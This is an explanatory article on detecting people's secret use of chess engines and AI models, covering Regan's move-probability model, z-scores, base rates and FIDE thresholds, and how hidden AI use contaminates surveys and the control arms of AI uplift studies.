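# Detecting Covert AI Assistance in Human Performance: Methods and Lessons from Chess Anti-Cheating

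## Covert assistance and the measurements it spoils

Covert assistance is the secret use of a machine for help that the rules of a game, exam or study forbid. The problem arose first in chess, where programs called engines have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s, and a strong one now runs on a phone. General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT have since made such help available to anyone who sits an exam, answers a survey or takes part in an experiment. When the help goes unnoticed, the result no longer measures what the person can do. An exam grade reflects the machine's work as well as the student's. An uplift study, which measures how much access to AI changes what people can do, loses the unaided group it needs for comparison. A human baseline, the human performance on a task against which an AI system is compared, partly reflects AI performance.

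Statistical detection in chess goes back to 2006, when Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik, his opponent in a world championship match, of consulting a computer during bathroom trips. No method then existed for checking such a charge against the moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong player, began building one. By 2022, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) was paying him to monitor tournaments, according to Time magazine.

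One of the best-known cases occurred at an open tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, when a phone was found in a toilet that grandmaster Igors Rausis had just used during a game. According to *GM Igors Rausis Under Cheating Investigation*, a Chess.com news report, Rausis was 58 and had already raised suspicions by climbing in recent years to a rating of almost 2700, an elite level. He signed a statement that the phone was his, and later confessed to cheating when faced with Regan's statistics.

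In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran an online survey about drones and privacy and logged what participants typed, copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). One participant pasted an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label that appears when a user selects part of ChatGPT's reply, then deleted those words before submitting. Most versions of the survey did not forbid AI, so the participant may have broken no rule, but a researcher who saw only the final answers would have taken the text for a human opinion.

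### Engines and ratings

An engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies and gives each position a value, usually measured in pawns. An advantage of 0.8 means one side stands better by about four fifths of a pawn. If the best move keeps that advantage and the player chooses one that keeps only 0.3, the player has lost half a pawn. *Computer move?*, a guide to cheating detection by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls this loss the "drop-off" from the best move. Weak players lose a lot per move, grandmasters lose very little, and someone who copies the engine loses nothing.

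Engines can also express a position's value as an expected result. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) describes how Stockfish, a free engine and the most popular one, calculates it. Stockfish projects how many of 1,000 games from the position would end in wins and draws, counts each win as 1 and each draw as 0.5, and divides the total by 1,000. With 400 wins and 400 draws, the value is 0.6. Unlike a value in pawns, this scale reflects that a half-pawn difference matters a great deal in a level position and hardly at all in one that is already won.

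The other number that detection needs is the Elo rating, which measures a player's strength from results against rated opponents. Beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The difference between two ratings predicts how many points a player will score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.91. Keren describes 1500 as the level of someone past the beginner stage, and Stockfish's top setting of 3190 as stronger than the world champion. Taken at face value, the Elo formula gives the 1500 player one point in roughly 17,000 games against that setting. A player who copies even a few of its moves is getting help from an engine far stronger than any human.

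### The vocabulary of detection

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a performance exceeds what is expected of an unassisted person of the same strength. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results scatter by chance. Suppose a player's rating implies about 100 agreements with the engine's first choice in 200 positions, with a standard deviation of 7. If the player agrees 121 times, the z-score is 3. If the scatter follows the bell curve, chance alone produces a score at least that high about once in 740 unassisted performances. The probability that this player is innocent is a different figure, because it also depends on how common cheating is.

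An exam can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students secretly use AI. The base rate, the share of people who really had forbidden help, is then 5%. A test flags 40 of those 50, so its detection power is 80%. It also flags 19 of the 950 honest students, so its false positive rate is 2%.

A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. The control arm is the group that goes without the treatment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 77 novices access to leading AI models and another 76 only the ordinary internet. Both groups then spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The difference between their results estimates the uplift from AI, but only as long as the control arm works without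 it.

### How common it is

Nobody knows how common covert assistance is in online chess, but account closures give some idea of the scale. Chess.com, which has about 200 million members, closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). It received about 1.04 million reports that month. Only 18 of the closed accounts belonged to titled players, those with a formal title for their playing strength, and none belonged to a grandmaster.

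Chess.com's monthly account closures rose from 54,398 in September 2023 (*New Records, New Champions, New Bots*, 2023) to 57,986 in August 2024 (*Speed Chess Championship Headlines September Updates*), about 105,000 by early 2025 (*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*), and 163,856 in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). In *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* (July 2025), the company's fair-play team attributed the growth to the number of new accounts and added that nearly 40% of closed accounts were at most two weeks old. But more players cannot fully explain the latest figures, because closures also rose as a share of active users, from 0.48% in December 2025 to 0.52% in January 2026 (*Fair Play Update*, 2026).

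These figures count accounts the platform closed for cheating, so they omit cheats who weren't caught, include any honest players whose accounts were closed by mistake, and count the same person more than once if they keep opening new accounts. They would rise if detection improved, even if cheating didn't increase. Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025 and granted 0.2% of them, but this is weak evidence that the closures were accurate, because the rate would also be low if the reviewers were hard to persuade.

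The problem looks far rarer in over-the-board play. Wenner (2016) reported in *Ken Regan ’81* that in 2015 Regan's software covered more than 31,000 player-performances (each being one player's moves throughout a tournament) and found a handful of indications of cheating.

Surveys can be much worse, and they vary widely. In the basic version of Xu and Malkin's survey, copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions pointed to AI use by 8% of the people recruited on Prolific, a platform for academic studies, although every Prolific participant denied using it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was 83.7%. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used AI, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM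 Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to their laboratory's studies. In the pilot study they describe in detail, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That figure is best read as an upper bound on AI use, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

### Judging a person and protecting a measurement

People look for covert assistance with two aims, which they often confuse. A tournament arbiter or an examination board wants to establish whether a particular person cheated, while a researcher wants an accurate measurement and may never need to know which people had help.

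In the exam with 1,000 students, the test flagged 59 people, of whom 19, nearly one in three, were honest. An exam board could not fairly punish anyone on that evidence alone. Yet 59 is reasonably close to the 50 students who actually used AI, because the 19 false alarms partly offset the 10 users the test missed. Anyone who knows the test's false-positive and false-negative rates can correct most of the remaining error.

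A false positive can end a chess player's career, so arbiters have good reason to demand strong evidence and let some cheats go. As of 2022, FIDE had never penalised a player on statistics alone, one of its directors told Time. Researchers have more reason to worry about the people a test misses, because they stay in the data. Suppose that 30% of people can complete a task alone and 50% can with AI. If 10 of the 100 people in the control arm secretly use AI, the arm's success rate rises to 32% and the measured uplift is 18 percentage points instead of 20, which is tolerable for most purposes. With 50 secret users, the measured uplift falls to 10 points, half the true effect, even if nobody looks suspicious.

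False positives also do some damage in research. Dropping an honest participant matters little if the mistake is random, but a test that flags unusually good work will tend to remove the best unaided performers. This makes the control arm look weaker than it is and the uplift look larger.

Covert AI use can affect more than averages. Rilla and colleagues point out that AI-written answers vary less than human ones and lean towards Western cultural norms, so they can hide real differences between people. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users differed from the rest on six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Careless clicking could explain this as well as AI could, but the distortion is the same either way for someone trying to learn what the public thinks about drones.

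Researchers don't need to punish anyone, so they can use gentler remedies. Xu and Malkin paid all participants, suspected or not. In the software experiment *Echoes of AI* (2025), a developer in the group without AI admitted in the exit questionnaire to having used it. The researchers checked that the developer's previous experience with AI resembled that of the AI group, then moved the developer's result to that group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. The team repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. These remedies all depend on participants admitting what they did. To deal with those who don't, researchers need some of the methods developed in chess.

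### Why chess is a favourable case

These methods depend on conditions that few other activities offer. After a game, anyone can use an engine to evaluate every move the player could have made, so each decision provides a little evidence. A player's rating predicts how well they should do, though Oxera notes that it can lag behind for a fast-improving teenager or for someone who trained through the pandemic without playing rated games. Researchers can also learn from a vast archive of games how people of each strength move without help. Lichess adds roughly 100 million games a month to its public database, and Oxera cites an analysis of 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Regan's model, which estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move, depends on all of this. Even so, Regan typically needs at least four games to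 spot a pattern.

An exam is more like a single game, often one without a scoring system. A multiple-choice paper has an answer key, but it doesn't show how bad each wrong answer is, and an essay has no single best next sentence. A student's earlier marks can stand in for a rating, but they are few and come from other exams. Universities have exam scripts from before ChatGPT, but most are answers to different questions.

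Uplift studies have even less evidence for detecting covert assistance. Hong and colleagues deliberately recruited novices, who had no record of laboratory skill to compare their results with. Participants did complete a questionnaire on biology experience and a test of nonverbal reasoning, but of the background measures the team examined, only the reasoning test predicted success at growing cells in the control arm. Assessors judged whether a culture met a set standard, and no machine could score each choice a participant made. Only five of the 76 control participants completed the core sequence of tasks, too few to establish what result would be abnormally good.

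A z-score requires an expected level of performance, which is what a human baseline is meant to establish. Contamination, meaning AI use by people whose results count as unaided, can therefore pass for ordinary human skill. The research organisation METR faced a practical form of this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which measures a task's difficulty by the time skilled people need to complete it. The people who supplied the times earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which also gave them a reason to use AI secretly. Hidden help would shorten the times and make the tasks look easier than they are.

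Without an archive or rating to rely on, researchers control participants' surroundings instead. METR's participants had their screens and audio recorded for manual review. The team kept 286 of about 460 attempts after removing failures, attempts on tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the study's laptops and network. Neither arrangement prevents participants from using AI at home. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that anyone can buy the AI access withheld from a control group.

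## Modelling how an unassisted player would move

The most direct way to look for engine help is to count how often a player chose the engine's first move. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, did this during the 2006 match and released his counts shortly before the seventh game in a letter reproduced in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006). He left out opening moves known from theory. Of Kramnik's 46 remaining moves in the second game, 40 were the first choice of Fritz 9, a commercial engine, and Danailov put the agreement over five games at 78%. His arithmetic was careless, since he counted 46 moves after the opening in the third game when Kramnik had made only 28. Still, a rate near 80% looks damning, because even players rated 2800 normally agree with an engine on fewer than 60% of their moves.

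### Why raw agreement misleads

Regan repeated the count and published his logs on a web page, *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*. For the second game he got almost the same figure, 85%. He then checked Kramnik's alternatives and found that in 25 of the 46 positions the move was basically forced, and a strong player finds such moves with or without an engine. In the other 21, the agreement with Fritz looked random. In the third game Regan got a much lower match rate than Danailov had, and found that Topalov agreed with the engine more often than Kramnik did. He concluded that the moves gave no decisive statistical evidence of cheating, but added that this did not prove that no cheating had occurred.

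Jason Buczyna, working with Regan, ran the second game through another engine, Rybka, and found that Kramnik matched it on 30 of his last 32 moves, including 16 in a row. Buczyna and Regan (2006) discussed by e-mail how far the second-best option trailed the best on each of these moves. On 21 of the 32, it trailed by so much that Regan considered the choice forced. On five more, Rybka gave the same value to two or more moves, so which one it listed first was partly luck. That leaves four matches in which Kramnik preferred the engine's move to a slightly weaker one, and two moves on which he went wrong.

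In the same exchange, Regan asked how large the gap between two moves must be for strong grandmasters to choose the better one 68% of the time. He guessed 0.2 to 0.3 pawns. On that basis, he gave Kramnik a 70% chance of finding one of the four moves unaided and an 85% chance of finding another. His later method uses the same idea, giving every available move a probability and adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices. It then compares that sum with the number of times the player chose the engine's first choice.

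How often an unassisted player would match a chess engine's moves depends on the player's rating and the positions faced, so no fixed limit suits every case. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, a talk to FIDE, gave average match rates that rise from 46% for players rated 2000 to 58% for those rated 2800. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69% of his moves at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament but scored only 3.5 points out of 9. A typical 2700 player would have matched about 62% in the positions he faced, compared with 56% in general.

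### A probability for every move

The model starts from an engine's value for each move the player could have made. In an interview for ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* (2022), Regan stressed that the model deliberately uses no specific chess knowledge. It contains only these values and a description of the player's skill, with no representation of the board or pieces.

The first step is to scale the differences in value. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) examined more than 150,000 games and found that players lose more value per move when they are well ahead or well behind than when the game is level. A half-pawn slip in a lopsided position is therefore weaker evidence about a player's skill. Regan and Haworth corrected for this by weighting each small stretch of value by 1/(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage at that point. Slipping from a level game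 to half a pawn down then counts as about 0.41, while slipping from 3 pawns ahead to 2.5 counts as about 0.13.

Write d_i for the scaled amount by which move i is worse than the best move. The probability that the player chooses move i is then

p_i = p_1^(exp((d_i / s)^c)), with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

Here p_1 is the probability of the best move, while s and c describe the player. For the best move d is 0, so the exponent is 1 and the formula returns p_1. For a worse move the exponent is greater than 1, which gives a probability smaller than p_1 because p_1 is between 0 and 1. To find p_1, a computer tries values until the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1.

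Regan calls s sensitivity. A *low* s is good, because it magnifies small differences and so marks a player who notices them. He calls c consistency, and a high c marks a player who rarely makes large mistakes. Take a position with three moves, the second worse than the best by 0.1 and the third by 0.5. Three slightly different players would choose as follows:

| Player | Best move | Worse by 0.1 | Worse by 0.5 |
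|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1, c = 0.5 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5 (more sensitive) | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| s = 0.1, c = 0.6 (more consistent) | 67% | 33% | 0.4% |

For the first player, the exponents are 1, 2.72 and 9.36, and 0.66 raised to those powers gives the probabilities in the top row. Halving s mostly helps the player tell the two good moves apart. Raising c hardly affects that choice but removes most of the blunders.

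The same formula accounts for forced moves. If the two alternatives were worse by 1.0 and 1.5, the first player would find the best move about 90% of the time. If they were worse by only 0.02 and 0.03, this would fall to 45%. A match in the first position is likely even without assistance, so it adds very little to a case against the player.

Most statistical models of choice multiply p_1 by a fraction to get the probability of an inferior option, but this one raises p_1 to a power because that fits actual play better. According to Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, multiplying greatly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while using powers underestimates it only slightly.

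In a German league game from 2014, White could recapture a pawn in three sensible ways. Regan's blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) gives his model's predictions for a player rated 2050: 58% for recapturing with a pawn, 14% with the knight and 10% with the bishop. In a database of 155 games with this position, White took with the pawn in 151, far more often than predicted. The position comes from a known opening, which is why so many players had reached it and could play the right move from memory. Regan leaves such positions out of his tests for that reason. He can therefore rarely check the predictions for a single position directly, because the positions with enough games are mostly memorised ones.

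### What s and c mean in rating points

To connect the two parameters with playing strength, Regan and Haworth gathered games in which both players had ratings close to a round number such as 2400. They skipped the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. Rybka 3, the strongest engine of its day, then valued up to 50 moves in every position, which took six to eight hours per game. For each rating group they looked for the s and c that best reproduced the moves people had played. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

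| Rating | s | c | Predicted matches | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

So the first player in the three-move example, with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, has a rating of roughly 2400. For weaker players, the predicted match rates are up to a percentage point too high. This error favours the player because it makes a given number of matches look less remarkable. In later versions, Regan has chosen s and c so that the predicted match rate and average loss equal the actual ones for each group.

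An analyst can also use the table in reverse, by finding the s and c that fit a set of one player's moves and looking up the corresponding rating. Regan calls this an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). It measures the quality of the moves rather than game results.

His favourite illustration is the Montreal tournament of 1979, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place with 12 points out of 18. Karpov had a reputation for accumulating small advantages and Tal for surviving wild complications. The fitted values match these reputations, with Karpov having the better s (0.016 against 0.026) and Tal the better c (0.36 against 0.31). These values come from a later version of the model and a different engine, so they cannot be compared with the table above. Karpov's IPR was 2625 ± 155, and his official rating was 2705. Tal's IPR was 2730 ± 185, and his official rating was 2615.

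Raw agreement would have given a very different picture of the two winners. In his 2013 talk, Regan reported that Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9%. Much of the gap came from the kinds of position they reached, for which the model projected 56.8% and 51.0%. Tal still matched more often than projected, but the margins of error on the two IPRs overlap so widely that 18 games are too few to establish which man played better. An IPR far above someone's rating may be a reason to look closer, but it is a coarse measurement.

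### From predictions to z-scores

Oxera describes the final step as a comparison between the IPR and the official rating. In Regan's own accounts, the test instead starts from the player's rating, looks up s and c for that rating, and predicts how an unassisted player of that strength would move in the same positions. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, compares this to painting the legal moves on a 1,000-sided die, giving each move a number of sides proportional to its probability, and rolling it once per position.

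Three predicted quantities serve as tests:

- **Move-matching** counts how often the player chose the engine's first move. The prediction is the sum of p_1 over all positions.
- **Equal-top-value matching** also counts any other move that the engine values as highly as its first. Some 8 to 10% of positions have more than one such move, and it would be unfair to make a player's score depend on which of them the engine happens to list first.
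- **Average scaled difference** measures how much value the player gave up per move. The prediction multiplies each d_i by its probability and adds up the results. Here it is an unusually *low* figure that counts against the player.

The die can also be used to calculate how much each total would vary by chance. In a position where the best move has probability p, the variance of the match count is p(1 − p). These variances add up across positions, and the square root of their sum is the standard deviation. The z-score is the difference between actual and predicted matches divided by this standard deviation.

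This calculation treats moves as independent, which Regan admits is false. Players follow plans, so one good move makes the next more likely, and totals vary more than they would if moves were independent. He therefore lowers the z-scores by 10 to 15%, an amount he derived from trials on real games.

The three tests can disagree, so it helps to have more than one, as the case of the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller shows. An accomplice, Cyril Marzolo, confessed to supplying most of the moves in four of Feller's games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. On the 71 moves in question, Regan predicted 60.1% agreement with Rybka and found 71.8%, a z-score of only 2.18. The test of average error gave a z-score of 3.37, and the IPR was 3240, beyond any human. In Feller's other five games the IPR was 2547. Regan mentions a rumour that the accomplice used a different engine. If so, that would explain the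 weak match rate, because two engines often pick different moves that are both good. The z-score of 3.37 depends on knowing from the confession which games to examine. Someone testing all nine would have found a weaker signal, so other methods are needed when help is occasional.

### The screening test and the full test

FIDE's rules provide for statistical checks in two stages. Regan notes in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for arbiters, that the rules do not require his software, although he designed his system around both stages. The quicker stage, a screening test, can score every player in a tournament within an hour of the games finishing. The score is based on how often their moves match the engine's and on their average loss, compared with the averages for players of the same rating.

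Regan expresses the result as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The expected score is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so most honest players fall between 40 and 60. A score of 65 corresponds to a z-score of 3, and chance produces a 70 only about once in 30,000 performances. In his lectures he labels 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. He avoids z-scores at this stage partly to remind arbiters that the number is not a verdict. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached 75 in a tournament but won only four points out of nine.

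Screening also helps with complaints. A suspicious opponent who replays a game with an engine running can count a match whenever the player's move tops the engine's list, even briefly, and can pick the stretch of the game that looks most suspicious. The screening test runs the engine the same way for everyone and covers moves 9 to 60 by default.

It does not account for how difficult the positions were. The full test, which needs hours of computing per game, applies the move-by-move model to the positions the player faced. Regan writes that only this test is suitable for statistical judgments.

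A hypothetical example shows how far the screening score and the full test can differ. Suppose a player rated about 2400 normally faces 44 forced positions in every 200, with a 90% chance of finding the best move in each, and 156 open ones, with a 45% chance. The player would be expected to make about 110 matches, with a standard deviation of 7, but makes 134 in one tournament. The screening score, which considers only matches, would be about 67, beyond the amber line. If 80 of the 200 positions in that tournament were forced, however, the full test would predict 126 matches with a standard deviation of 6. The z-score would then be 1.3, which about one honest player in ten would reach.

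In Regan's experience, when a player with a high screening score goes on to the full test, the most common finding is that the positions were more forcing or clear-cut than usual. A score above 65 often falls to a normal one. Regan gave the same explanation for Kramnik's endgame in 2006, but the effect can now be measured.

### How well calibrated the predictions are

A z-score of 3 is useful only if unassisted players reach it as rarely as the bell curve implies. To check this, Regan needs many honest tournaments. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), Regan says he trained the model on all available in-person games at slow time controls from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were within 10 points of a marker rating, with markers every 25 points from 1025 to 2825. He accepted a wider range of ratings below 1500 and above 2500, where games are scarcer. A few of these players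 must have cheated, but if in-person cheating is as rare as he believes, their games hardly affect the averages.

He assembles what he calls "Frankenstein players" from such games. Each is a set of games by different people of similar rating, treated as if one person had played them all in a single event. He draws millions of these sets at random, mostly of 4, 9 or 16 games, and adjusts the standard deviations until the high z-scores follow the bell curve. In his 2022 talk, he puts the relative error of the predictions at about 4% for most rating levels. A bookmaker who used the model to set odds on chess moves would need a margin of only 5% to be safe from clever gamblers.

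That figure comes from Regan's own checks on the kind of games he trained on. The trials establish what he calls safety, meaning that honest players do not get high scores more often than they should. They cannot measure detection power, because the artificial players do not cheat. Regan has knowingly given up some detection power by not using a less transparent method, such as a neural network, which could probably catch more cheating. He considers such methods brittle and wants to be able to explain each result.

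Regan's 2017 post describes how a model can pass tests of this kind and still be wrong. He had added a term for moves that look good at first but bad after deeper search, or the reverse. The new version fitted the frequencies of first-choice, second-choice and third-choice moves five to ten times more closely. But in one position, reached in 911 recorded games, 94 players had chosen a rook move that the new version gave almost no chance. Regan compares this to timing a race with stopped watches. If the frozen times happen to have the same spread as the runners' real times, the averages come out right although no watch is measuring anything. He has since replaced the troublesome parameter. By his 2024 account, the revised model ranks an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions and predicts players' moves correctly 2 to 3 percentage points more often.

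### Perfect games from before the engines

The best-known criticism comes from Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, two computer scientists at the University of Kent. In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess* (2015), they looked for games that would seem suspicious today although nobody could have cheated in them. According to *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess player's summary of the paper, they ran Stockfish at a shallow depth over the 120,000 pre-2005 games that Oxera cites, most of them played before 1950. They then analysed the most suspicious games more deeply, round after round, until 250 remained.

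Barnes and Hernandez-Castro found many long runs of moves that the engine could not improve on. Max Weiss played 26 in a row in New York in 1889, Paul Morphy played ten in 1857, and Walter Browne played 23 against Jan Timman in 1980. Oxera puts the number of players who would have come under suspicion at 92 or more. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are not safe evidence of cheating, even for opening a case.

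Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, replied by running the full method on seven of the games. It cleared every player, with z-scores below 2.75, the minimum that FIDE's guidelines then accepted as statistical support for an accusation. Browne's game scored below 0.5. The positions in these games were unusually forcing, so the model predicted many matches with the engine from anyone of that strength. Oxera writes that Barnes and Hernandez-Castro had applied Regan's system, but the measures that Haworth and colleagues attribute to them are simpler: agreement with the engine (counting equally good moves as matches) and average loss. Neither accounts for how tempting the alternative moves were.

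The reply is convincing for those seven games, though it comes from the people who built the method and does not cover the rest of the 92. The main warning still applies, because anyone who searches 120,000 games for the most perfect ones will find some astonishing play. An accuser who has noticed one brilliant game has done the same search on a smaller scale. Regan himself prefers at least 100 positions for screening.

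### Engine settings and difficult positions

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro raised a second problem, arguing that a game has no definitive match rate. An engine's preferred move can change as it searches deeper, so the match rate depends on when the search stops. And if the engine spreads its work over several processor threads, two runs with identical settings can give different answers.

Haworth and colleagues accept this and recommend running the engine on a single thread, from a fresh start, with every setting recorded, so that another analyst can reproduce the result exactly. A reproducible result can still come from the wrong depth or engine, and an accomplice's engine may well differ from the examiner's. Regan protects the player by training and testing with the same settings. If a deeper search lowers everybody's match rate, it lowers the expected rate too. Danailov had no expected rate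 to compare his percentages with, and he did not give the settings needed to reproduce them.

Even with fixed settings, the engine's values measure how bad a mistake is but not how hard it is for a person to avoid. In his May 2024 lecture, Regan sorted the moves from that year's Candidates tournaments, which choose the challengers for the world titles, by thinking time. The players had an average rating of 2627 and performed close to it overall. Their IPR was well over 3000 on moves they made within five seconds, but about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. People play obvious moves fast and get stuck on hard ones, and the model corrects for only part of this difference in difficulty. An accuser who picked out only a grandmaster's quickest moves could therefore make honest play look superhuman.

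### Players who are better than their ratings

Everything in the full test is based on the player's rating, so a rating that lags behind the player's true strength distorts the result. If a 13-year-old girl has improved by 200 points since her last rated games, the model underestimates how well she will play, and her z-scores come out too high.

Adding more games averages out luck, but not an error in a player's rating. By Regan's 2013 figures, 200 rating points are worth about 3 percentage points of match rate. For an honest player underrated by 200 points, that means six extra matching moves over 200 positions, which adds less than 1 to the z-score. Over 300 games with 30 positions each, it means 270 extra matching moves against a standard deviation of about 47, which raises the z-score by more than 5. For this reason, Regan warns against applying his formulas to such long records.

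He therefore estimates what the rating ought to be. In autumn 2020 he compared the play of young people in youth events with their official ratings, which the pandemic had frozen, and derived a simple rule. For each month without a rating update, the rule now adds 25 points for children under 12, 20 for those aged 12 and 13, and 15 for older teenagers, with smaller additions above 2000. In large open tournaments he often adjusts the ratings of more than half the entrants. He says the rule still works with only small changes, and that the model has enough cross-checks to reveal a biased rating as long as not everyone in the event is cheating.

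These are average rates of improvement, and Regan calls the formula back-of-the-envelope. He has also pointed out that nobody had rigorously studied how fast young players improve. A prodigy who improves faster than average will still play better than the model predicts, and it can be hard to distinguish this from slight assistance using the moves alone.

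## Setting a threshold from base rates and the number of players tested

As with the exam students, the share of flagged players who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. Say a million performances at in-person tournaments include 100 with engine help, and all 100 reach a z-score of 3. About 1 in 741 honest performances also reaches that score by luck, which adds roughly 1,350 false alarms, so about 93% of the 1,450 flagged players are innocent. Reading "1 in 741" as the chance that a flagged player is innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy.

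### From a rare score to the odds of cheating

The same count gives a general rule. Suppose officials test N performances and a share b of them, the base rate, involved forbidden help. The test flags N × b × power of the cheats and N × (1 − b) × false positive rate of the honest players. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged player cheated:

odds of cheating = b / (1 − b) × power / false positive rate

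The first fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has looked at the moves. The second measures how much a flag should change those odds.

For in-person chess, Regan puts the base rate at 1 in 10,000, perhaps nearer 1 in 5,000. For online chess his figure is about 1 in 50. If the test catches every cheat, the rule gives these odds:

| z-score of at least | Honest performances that reach it | Odds of cheating online (1 in 50) | Odds of cheating in person (1 in 10,000) |
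|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 62 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 13 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 640 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 93,500 | 1,900 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 71,000 to 1 | 350 to 1 |

If the in-person base rate is 1 in 5,000, the odds that a player cheated double. Even then, a score of 4.25 leaves about a 5% chance that the player is innocent, compared with about 1 in 1,900 online.

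No real test catches every cheat. Even on the moves his accomplice supplied, Sébastien Feller's highest z-score was only 3.37. If the scores of in-person cheats averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, only 16% would reach 5, and the odds at that threshold would fall from 350 to 1 to about 55 to 1. If only 10% did, the odds would be 35 to 1.

A z-score of 4 is weaker evidence of cheating when the test has low power, because fewer cheats reach 4 while the number of honest players who do stays the same. In his 2022 lecture, Regan argued that low power leaves the odds unchanged, because a less sensitive test would also give fewer high scores to brilliant honest players. That would be true if high scores fell by the same proportion in both groups, but he calibrates his z-scores so that honest players reach 4 about once in 31,574 performances, however many cheats do.

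The odds in the table also describe everyone above a threshold as a group, and the case against a player who only just reaches it is weaker. If online cheats averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 1, the odds for all players above 4.25 would be about 1,500 to 1. The odds for a player who scored exactly 4.25 would be about 130 to 1, because cheats outnumber honest players by much more at higher scores.

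### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold score at 4.25 online and 5.00 over the board when there is no evidence besides the moves. A higher score creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut. The score combines the three tests in Regan's model, the only method FIDE has approved so far.

FIDE claims odds of about 1,000 to 1 at the online threshold and says the in-person threshold is set similarly. It compares these odds with "comfortable satisfaction", the sports-law standard of proof that falls between balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In chess, FIDE interprets this standard as 99% to 99.9% confidence, or odds between roughly 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Regan prefers 99.5%, which would make one decision in 200 wrong.

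The online claim requires that about 1 in 95 players cheat and that the test catch every cheat. That base rate is at the cautious end of Regan's 2022 range of 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. If the test also catches every cheat in person, his base rates there give odds of 350 to 700 to 1, which is also within FIDE's range. If it caught only one cheat in ten, the online odds would be about 100 to 1, which is barely enough, and the in-person odds would be 35 to 70 to 1, which is too low.

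The thresholds also depend on the far end of the bell curve, where a small error in the model can greatly change the false positive rate. If honest scores scatter 10% more widely than the model assumes, a reported 5.00 is really a 4.55, which honest players reach about once in 364,000 performances instead of once in 3.5 million. False positives rise roughly tenfold, and the in-person odds drop from 350 to 1 to about 36 to 1. At 4.25, false positives rise about fivefold, which leaves the online odds at around 365 to 1.

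An error of 10% is quite possible, since Regan's correction for dependent moves is itself 10 to 15%. His trials with artificial honest players check the size of the correction, but they provide little evidence about scores as high as 5, because ten million such players would produce only about three scores that high, and the artificial players share games with one another. An outdated rating could do even more harm. If it adds 0.8 to an honest player's z-score, the chance of reaching 5 rises nearly fiftyfold.

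### Why 2.50 can be enough with other evidence

FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 or higher as supporting evidence when there is other evidence of cheating. On its own, such a score means little in over-the-board play, because the odds are still 62 to 1 in favour of innocence. But other evidence changes the prior odds. Suppose an arbiter finds a player with a phone during a game, and half of the players caught this way are cheating. The prior odds are then even, and a score of 2.50 raises them to as much as 161 to 1 in favour of cheating. If only one in ten is cheating, the score raises the odds to about 18 to 1, which falls short of the "comfortable satisfaction" standard.

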